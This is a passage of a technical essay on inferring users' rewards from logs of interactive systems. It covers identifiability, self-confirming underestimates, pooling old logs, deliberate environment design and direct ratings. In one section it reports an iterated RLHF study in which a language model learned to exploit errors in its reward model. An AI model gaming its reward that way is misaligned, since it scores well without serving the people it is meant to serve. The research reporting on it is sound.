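| Maximum causal entropy | Any value fits equally well | Unlimited |

The first version mistakes the system's habit for the users' taste. The second is the full maximum-entropy model for random transitions, which Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

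$$\mathbb{P}(\zeta \mid \theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(S_0) \prod_t T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)\; e^{\theta^\top \phi(\zeta)}.$$

This removes the false preference, but it yields a precise estimate that people value both pages equally, and the log contains no evidence for that either. This happens because higher weights in this model make lucky outcomes more likely, as if users could influence the system's chance events. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which someone can take a safe route to a reward of 1 or try a shortcut that half the time ends in a loss of 100. If the person discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model predicts the shortcut, even though the safe route always has the higher expected reward.

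Maximum causal entropy avoids this by modelling only the user's choices, each given what the user knows at the time. The transition probabilities still help to predict where an action leads, but the probability of the outcome that followed enters the likelihood as a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's randomness.

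Under this model, one can calculate how much a session reveals about the weights. Let $F(s,a)$ be the feature counts that a user can expect from the rest of the session after taking action $a$ on page $s$. Without discounting, the information in one session is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t)}\big(F(S_t,a)\big)\Big].$$

Only differences between the user's own options provide information about the user's objective. A choice is informative if the user might reasonably take either option and the options lead to different places.

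Path entropy can therefore be a poor guide to how much we can learn from a log. Suppose a page has two links, and users pick each about half the time. If one link opens the article 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the standard error of the article's weight after 15,000 sessions is 0.082. If an update makes the first link always open the article and the second never, path entropy falls, but the estimate becomes more precise, with a standard error of 0.016. If a later update makes both links always open the article, the clicks may stay as varied as before, but they provide no information about the weight. Optimisation can thus make a log more informative at first and less informative later.

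This may help explain why Li and colleagues reported that reward recovery got worse when the connections were loose. At connection factor 32, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least two of a state's four actions can lead to the state with the highest estimated value, compared with 8 per cent at factor 8 and 0.6 per cent at factor 2. Once the optimised system makes both actions lead to that state, a user's choice between them reveals nothing about rewards. Nobody has tested this explanation on the simulation.

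### The formula that Li and colleagues print

Like the first version in the table, the likelihood in Li and colleagues' 2020 paper omits transition probabilities. This is correct when every action's result is certain, but the initial systems in their simulation were random. If their code follows the printed formula, the first-round estimates partly reflect where the initial system happened to send users.

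The optimised systems in later rounds are predictable, so the formula could be correct for them if the code includes in $Z(\theta)$ only the paths that the current system allows. If the code includes every path that the fixed connections would permit, it treats a page that the system has stopped showing as one that users could have visited but chose not to. The page's estimated reward would then fall because the system had withdrawn it.

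The printed formula doesn't show which of these the code does, and it may be an abbreviation. Even code that includes the transition probabilities can be inexact. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning only approximate the expected visit counts when transitions are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their experiments, an exact algorithm recovered rewards better.

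### Errors that confirm themselves

An estimate can also stay wrong when the code is correct. Suppose a site can answer a query with either of two pages, X and Y, which are worth 1 and 0.5 to users. The estimates from the first log happen to be 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the site now opens Y for everyone. An error of 0.8 would not be unusual if 99.99 per cent of sessions shared a feature, because it would be about one standard error.

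The next log contains no visits to X, and the model, which takes the new system into account, predicts none whatever X's weight is. The likelihood therefore doesn't change with that weight, so the new log provides no evidence about it. Pooling the new log with the old one leaves the estimate near 0.2, while estimating the rewards afresh from the new log leaves X's weight at its starting value. In either case, every user gets 0.5 less than the site could provide, and more sessions don't help.

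Overestimates are easier to correct. If the first log had led to an overestimate of X's value, the site would have kept sending people to X, and later logs would have shown how they responded. As long as the site offered an alternative, people disappointed by X would take it, and the estimate would fall. A loop that always follows its latest estimates therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. If the code also treats withdrawn pages as rejected ones, the underestimate gets worse.

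Economists and engineers call this problem incomplete learning. It arises under certainty equivalence, the policy of acting as if the current estimates were exactly right. Suppose a shop's true demand is $10-p$ items at price $p$, so the best price is 5, with a revenue of 25. After some unlucky early sales, the owner believes that demand is $14-\tfrac{7}{3}p$. Under that belief the best price is 3, at which she expects to sell 7 items. True demand at that price is also $10-3=7$, so her sales match her forecast each week, and she continues to earn 21 instead of 25. She can't discover her error from sales at a single price, because they give only one equation for the demand curve's two unknowns.

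*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes the same trap for an online retailer that bids for advertising clicks. If its estimates suggest that advertising isn't worthwhile, the retailer bids zero and learns nothing more from clicks. Before that point, certainty equivalence can work well because the best bid changes with the remaining stock and time, which keeps producing informative data. An interactive system has less of this natural variation if its best answer to a query is the same every day.

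The trap doesn't occur if learning doesn't depend on the decisions being made. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows that a seller who already knows how strongly demand reacts to price can use certainty equivalence (setting prices as if its current estimates were correct) without experimenting, because its prices don't interfere with learning the rest of the demand model. If the seller also has to learn how demand reacts to price, its prices determine how quickly it does so. An operator that infers users' rewards from their behaviour on its own site is in the second position, because the site's design determines which choices users can make.

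### Ambiguity that exists before the first round

Not all of the uncertainty about a reward comes from the loop. Even a complete record of how people behave on one version of a site usually fits many reward functions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the classic result for users who always choose the best action. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a list $R$ of rewards for the pages fits the policy $\pi$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

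$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

$P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between pages under the user's policy, and $P_a$ contains those for always taking action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each page to the user, so the inequality holds when no other action would lead to better pages. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because then no action is better than any other.

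Amin and Singh separate harmless ambiguity about the reward function from ambiguity that matters. The harmless kind comes from adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which never changes what such a user does on any site. The kind that matters is between reward functions that produce the same behaviour on the present site but would produce different behaviour elsewhere. In one of their grid worlds, a figure always takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y. The figure might want only x, or it might also want y a little.

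One experiment measured how serious this can be in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Each estimate of the rewards was based on the complete policy in a single maze. Across many combinations of maze and estimation setting, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square, over half the largest reward.

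Random choices reveal more than perfect ones, because their frequencies show how much better one option is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that ambiguity remains nonetheless. For users who receive an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$, one can pick any number $v(s)$ for each page, and the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

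will produce exactly the observed policy. With 64 pages and four actions, there are 256 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 192 independent numbers, since the four probabilities on each page must add up to 1, so 64 values remain free.

Inferring the user's objective is difficult because behaviour doesn't separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose the panda article always leads to a page of related stories that people can't reach any other way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for the article and none for the stories produces the same behaviour as no reward for the article and 1.11 for the stories. A designer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether removing the stories would do no harm, as in the first case, or destroy all the value, as in the second.

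Li and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the page, not on the action. For two actions $a$ and $b$ on the same page, the formula for the user's choices then becomes

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of page $s'$ to the user. If different actions lead to sufficiently different pages across the site, these equations determine all the values up to a constant, and the rewards follow from them. If the system sends every action on a page to the same next page, both sides are zero and the equations reveal nothing.

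Designers know the transition rule, so they can calculate how many combinations of rewards each version of the site leaves undetermined, even with unlimited data. Any increase after the first version is due to the redesigns, not to the ambiguity that was there at the start. The calculation covers only what designers could learn in principle, and they may learn much less from a finite log of similar sessions.

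### When the missing information matters

An operator that only wants to keep serving people on their current routes can mostly ignore these gaps. Gleave and Toyer explain that if the true reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward, whatever the true weights are. A program that reproduces users' average feature counts will therefore do as well as they do, even if the reward it infers is wrong.

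Redesign is different because it changes which options people have. Cao and colleagues compare this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in people's behaviour shift when policy changes. Predicting how people will respond to a new system requires knowing the reward they are actually pursuing, because a reward that only fits their old behaviour may fail.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) shows that a redesign based on responses to a single policy can fail however large the log is. In its model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as a site and its users do. The leader estimates the follower's reward from the responses and uses the estimate to choose a better policy. The paper constructs games in which responses to any one fixed policy leave two reward functions indistinguishable, although they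 call for different policies from the leader. No method can then guarantee a result close to the best with a probability above one half. This is a worst case, and in other games the missing information may not affect the leader's choice.

Every round of ISO redesigns the system, so ISO itself needs some of the information that it may destroy. It needs less when there is little left to improve, as when the system already sends users to pages they value highly. But if the system has settled on mediocre pages because ISO underestimated the value of better ones, ISO needs the missing information to correct that error.

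A gap in the estimated rewards can be harmless on the current site but matter for a new task. Suppose the operator of the panda site wants to use the estimates to design a children's encyclopedia. If users went straight to the article in every recent session, the operator can't tell from the log whether to give pictures more space. An estimate from older logs, recorded when users still had a choice, could be out of date if what they want has changed since.

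The loss matters most when an operator uses the log to judge whether people are better off. Suppose the picture-seekers on the redesigned site settle for the photograph in the article, which is worth half as much to them as the page of pictures. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they get 0.45 and the article readers get 0.9, for an average of 0.72, down from 0.81 on the original site. But the log looks the same as if everyone had wanted to read the article, so an operator relying on it would put the average at 0.9 and report an improvement.

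## Ways to keep the objective learnable

An operator that keeps its old logs already has some of the variety that its latest log lacks, because each redesign gives the same people different options. Suppose a site offers pages A and B in round one, and 73 per cent of users choose A. In round two it offers B and C, and 62 per cent choose B. A common model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

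$$\mathbb{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)}.$$

The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds, which is $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$ in round one and $\ln(62/38) = 0.49$ in round two.

| Data | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one only | 0.99 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Round two only | Unknown | 0.49 | Unknown |
| Both rounds | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.48 |

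B is worth about 0.5 more than C, and A about 1.5 more than C. Only the overall level remains unknown. An operator that looks only at the latest log learns that B beats C but has no reason to bring back A, which users prefer to both.

The two rounds can be compared only because both include B. If round two had offered C and D, the logs would give the difference within each pair but no way to compare one pair with the other. The calculation also assumes that people choose as consistently in round two as in round one. If their choices were twice as erratic in round two, perhaps because the page was new to them, a 62–38 split would correspond to a difference of about 1 on the scale of round one.

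### What several versions of a site reveal

On most sites a click also leads to further choices, so behaviour on a single version leaves one unknown number $v(s)$ for every page. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different versions can reduce these unknowns to a single constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this requirement as a condition that a designer can compute.

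If people want the same things under both versions, the formula for the reward must give the same answer for each:

$$\lambda \log \pi^1(a \mid s) + v^1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\,v^1(s') = \lambda \log \pi^2(a \mid s) + v^2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\,v^2(s').$$

This is one equation for each combination of page and action, and the unknowns are two values per page. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two versions fix the reward up to a constant exactly when

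$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma T^1_{a_n} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_n} \end{pmatrix} = 2S-1,$$

where $S$ is the number of pages, $n$ the number of actions, and $T_a$ the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. The rank counts the independent equations. A site with 64 pages and four actions has 256 equations for 128 unknowns, and 127 of the equations must be independent.

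If the second version is the same as the first, the rank is only 64, so once the loop has settled, further rounds lengthen the log without reducing the ambiguity. Each altered page can add at most four independent constraints, one per action, so redesigning a single page leaves at least 60 of the original 64 numbers free. The designer has to alter at least 16 pages for the condition to hold, and even that may not be enough.

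The requirement is weaker if the reward depends on only a few features, because there are fewer weights to find. But the theorem assumes the designer knows the user policy exactly under both versions. Two versions that differ only slightly can meet the condition and still require a very large log, because small errors in the estimated policies then produce large errors in the rewards. The analyst also needs to know $\lambda$, which measures how random people's choices are, because otherwise the rewards have no fixed unit.

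Some ambiguity remains however many versions people use. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the day of the week, changes independently of what people do. Someone who enjoys every page more on Saturdays may click exactly like someone who doesn't. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between designs, since no design can change the day, but it means the operator can't infer from clicks whether people were happier on Saturdays.

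If users always choose the best action, their behaviour on each version of the site rules out some possible rewards, and the true reward is among those that remain. Amin and Singh show that if the designer can choose any transition rules, the number of versions needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If the designer has to pick from a fixed list, choosing the most informative version each time is close to the best strategy.

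*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple method for a designer who can also add known rewards, such as small payments. On every page, the user can stay or move to a reference page, and the designer adds a bonus or a charge for staying. The user's choice shows whether the page's own reward is above or below a threshold set by that bonus or charge. Each repetition halves the range of possible rewards for all pages at once, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven repetitions bring the error below 0.01.

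The Interactive System Optimizer instead picks redesigns to serve people well under the current estimate. Amin and colleagues find no general guarantee that a learner can identify the reward when it doesn't choose the tasks. If the same task keeps returning, the learner gains no new information about the reward, although it can do well by copying what the person did the first time.

### Pooled choices in language-model training

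*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of reusing old data over several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a fixed model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these picks and then trained the language model to score well on it. They usually repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

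Pooling the picks from all rounds gave better results than using only the latest ones. Wolf and colleagues plot the judge's scores against the language model's distance from its starting point, measured in nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence. After a single round, the score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats because the language model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. In the fourth round, scores stayed above zero even at large distances, whether the reward model used all the picks or only recent ones. The advantage of pooling was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

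However, the pooled set was also four times as large by the last round. When the researchers drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the latest set, it did only slightly better than the latest set. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from having more data, not from including earlier rounds. The comparison is also uneven because the run on the latest picks had only four seeds. Pooling is still attractive for an operator because the old choices are already in the log, though training takes more compute each round.

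Keeping old reward models instead of old data worked less well. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging them did no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, some combinations performed nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, probably because the reward model had come closer to the judge and less error was left to correct. This levelling off is weak evidence of a lasting plateau because only one more round followed. A small gap remained after four rounds with every method.

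The language model adapted to each new reward model, but the judge never changed, so picks from round one were still valid in round four. The experiment therefore tests pooling under the most favourable conditions, which real users may not provide.

### Checking that old choices still hold

Old data can mislead if users' preferences have changed. In the three-page example, suppose users now like A and B equally. The pooled logs still put A about 1.5 above C, although the gap is now about 0.5, so the operator may bring back A, believing that users prefer it to B.

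The operator can test this by bringing back an earlier version for a random sample of people who used the site in round one. It gives them the choice between A and B again and waits for their behaviour to settle, because their first clicks may only reflect having forgotten the old layout. It then compares their choices with the ones they made in round one. With about 1,000 independent choices in each log, a difference of up to four percentage points could easily be chance.

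If the share choosing A has fallen, the later version or something outside the site may have changed what people want. A second group that has stayed on the round-one version throughout can help separate these explanations.

| Returning users who choose A | Users who never left the old version and choose A | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | The preference between A and B has not changed |
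| 50% | 50% | Something other than the redesign changed it |
| 50% | 73% | The later version changed it, or habits from that version persist |

In the last case, the operator can extend the test, since habits should fade as people use the old version. A new taste might fade too, so a return to 73 per cent would not prove that only habits had changed. If the site did change people's wants, the operator has to decide whether to serve the earlier wants or the later ones. Carroll and colleagues could not settle that choice with any of their eight objectives.

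Holding some users out of the redesigns is feasible, as Pandora showed by keeping listeners in the same advertising groups for 21 months. But these users miss the improvements, so on the panda site each session on the original version is worth 0.81 instead of 0.9. If 1 per cent of users are held out, the average over all users falls by only 0.0009, but the same people take the whole loss each time. The group also becomes less representative as its members leave.

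A quicker test is to offer A and C together, which neither round did. This doesn't require anyone to return to an old version for months. The pooled estimates predict that 82 per cent of people will choose A. Among 500 people, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so a result of 70 per cent would show that the two logs and the new choices do not fit one fixed set of rewards. It would not show which preference had changed, or whether people instead choose in a way the model doesn't describe. A result near 82 per cent would support continued pooling.

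### Varying the system on purpose

Earlier versions were not designed to be informative, so the operator may learn more from new ones built for that purpose. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to choose them. The method starts with a probability distribution $P$ over the rewards that might explain the behaviour so far. It then looks for the environment in which uncertainty about the reward would do the most damage:

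$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\Big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\Big].$$

Here $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best achievable value in environment $T$ if the reward were $R$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the value of a policy $\pi$ chosen without knowing $R$. The difference is the loss from not knowing the reward. An environment scores high if the best behaviour there depends on which plausible reward is correct. An impossible task scores low because no policy does well in it, and uncertainty about pages that no sensible policy would visit doesn't affect the score. If the largest loss is zero, optimising the average of the plausible rewards already gives the best policy in every available environment.

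One experiment used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the other two goals never appeared in the data. An optimised site has the same problem when everyone goes straight to the same page. When the method moved the obstacles between rounds, it found all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

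Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested a version for larger problems on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained new policies on the inferred rewards in environments where they had never observed the expert. The table shows average results with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance.

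| Source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Randomly chosen environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

Demonstrations from several environments gave higher averages than demonstrations from one in every task, although the difference was negligible in the maze when the environments were chosen at random. It is less certain that choosing environments deliberately works better than choosing them at random. Random choice scored slightly higher in two of the four tasks, and every difference between the two methods was less than twice its standard error. A further test in the continuous maze also supports using varied environments, since more demonstrations from a single environment brought no significant improvement,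 while results from deliberately chosen environments improved until about 25 demonstrations.

Inferring a reward is not always the best approach. In the Swimmer task, two methods that only imitated the expert in one environment scored 110 and 130. The behaviour they learned happened to work in nearly every environment, so they did not need to infer the expert's reward.

The experts in these experiments act nearly optimally in each new environment, whereas people need time to learn a changed site. Informative designs can also inconvenience users. In the maze, the designer has to block the way to the first goal to discover the second, and a detour of five steps reduces the reward by 41 per cent when $\gamma = 0.9$. An operator can limit the harm by testing such designs on a small group, preferably volunteers.

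#### Random changes in a few sessions

A site can instead vary its responses at random in a small share of sessions. In the earlier example, page X is worth 1 and page Y 0.5, but the site opens Y for everyone because it estimates X at only 0.2. Random variation could correct this underestimate. Suppose the site shows links to both pages in a random 1 per cent of 15,000 sessions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 62 per cent of these 150 users choose X. From these choices, the site would estimate that X is 0.5 above Y, with a standard error of 0.17, which is strong evidence against its old estimate that X is 0.3 below Y.

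This works only if the site lets people choose, because pages that the site opened at random would not in themselves show what people prefer. What people did next might still be informative, for example if those who got X searched again less often.

The loss from such a test can be small. If X is worth only 0.2, people in the test lose about 0.15 per session, partly because they need an extra click, for a total of about 22 over the 150 sessions. If X is worth 1, opening it directly in the next round gains 0.45 in each of 15,000 sessions, or 6,750 in total. The expected gain in the next round therefore exceeds the loss from the test if the chance that X is the better page is greater than about one in 300.

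If the same 150 sessions had to cover 30 withdrawn pages, each page would get five and the standard error would be about 0.9. The operator would then need more test sessions or a way to pick the most informative pages.

Random sessions also measure people's first reactions, which may include confusion. To measure adapted behaviour, an operator has to keep the same people in the test for longer. Random variation can also speed up changes in what people want, as a little noise did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

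### Penalties and slower change

A penalty on predictability or on distance from a reference version can keep the site opening less favoured pages. Suppose the reference version opens two pages equally often and the distance penalty has a weight of 0.1. If one page is estimated to be 0.3 worse than the other, the best rule under the penalty still opens it in 4.7 per cent of sessions, or about 700 out of 15,000. If it is estimated to be 0.8 worse, the site opens it in only about five sessions out of 15,000.

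A penalty thus produces the least data about the pages that the operator underestimates most. Random tests on a fixed share of sessions don't have this weakness, and they can be limited to a few people, whereas a penalty affects everyone. If the estimate is right, each user loses about 0.014 per session on average under the penalty.

Experiments provide some support for staying near a reference version, but mostly as a way to improve performance. Wolf and colleagues used the same weak distance penalty in all their main runs and varied the starting point of each round. Restarting the language model from its original version was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest version, the model became less random and could not recover from exploiting the reward model in the second round. Its average score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Starting between the original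 and latest versions steadily improved average performance but did not rescue the worst runs.

Restarting a language model before retraining it has little effect on its users, because they never see the intermediate versions, but restarting a website would make people relearn an earlier version. Restarting also limits how far the system can improve, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge for their language model. Penalties similarly limited improvement in Li and colleagues' neural-network simulation, and a penalty as large as Mandal and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires would limit it far more.

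Changing the site more slowly also protects the data. If the operator waits until people have learned each version before changing it again, fewer clicks in the log come from confusion. If the operator changes only part of the site at a time, consecutive versions share more options, as the two rounds in the first example shared B. Rank and colleagues' simulations suggest that waiting can help a loop settle, but they did not test whether waiting makes the reward easier to infer.

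Keeping changes small conflicts with making them informative. On the site with 64 pages and four actions, a designer who alters four new pages per round needs at least four redesigns before the combined logs can identify a reward that depends on both page and action. If people take six months to adapt each time, four redesigns take two years, and what they want may change in that time. Current users also have to wait for improvements that the designer could already make. Testing large changes on a small group, then releasing them slowly to everyone else, would avoid part of this conflict.

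### Asking people directly

Direct ratings can reveal dissatisfaction that clicks cannot, however many are logged. When the picture-seekers on the panda site settle for the photograph in the article, the log doesn't show that they got less than they wanted. If they honestly rate what they found at 0.5 and everyone else rates it at 1, the average of 100 ratings will be about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.02, so the operator can see that some people are not getting what they want. Written comments could show that these people are looking for pictures.

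Separate ratings can also distinguish the value of a page, such as the panda article, from the value of what always follows it, such as its related stories. A single rating for the whole session gives only their sum, and even a thousand such ratings would not separate the two values if every session were the same. Whole-session ratings therefore work best when the sessions vary.

Exact scores for every trajectory greatly improved the results of the Interactive System Optimizer at connection factor 32, but real users would never provide them. Amin and colleagues analyse a less demanding form of feedback. The system proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal isn't good enough. With $d$ unknown rewards and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of unsatisfactory proposals grows at most in proportion to $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, whatever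 the order of the tasks. For 63 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 26,000 before any constant factor, so the guarantee is of little practical use at that size. A typical series of tasks might require far fewer corrections.

Asking for ratings interrupts users, but an operator can limit this by asking only a few people. A low response rate is harder to correct. If dissatisfied users on the panda site were twice as likely to respond, the average rating would be 0.71 instead of 0.8. People may also rate strategically, as some of Cen and colleagues' listeners did, unless they believe their answers will not affect what they see later.
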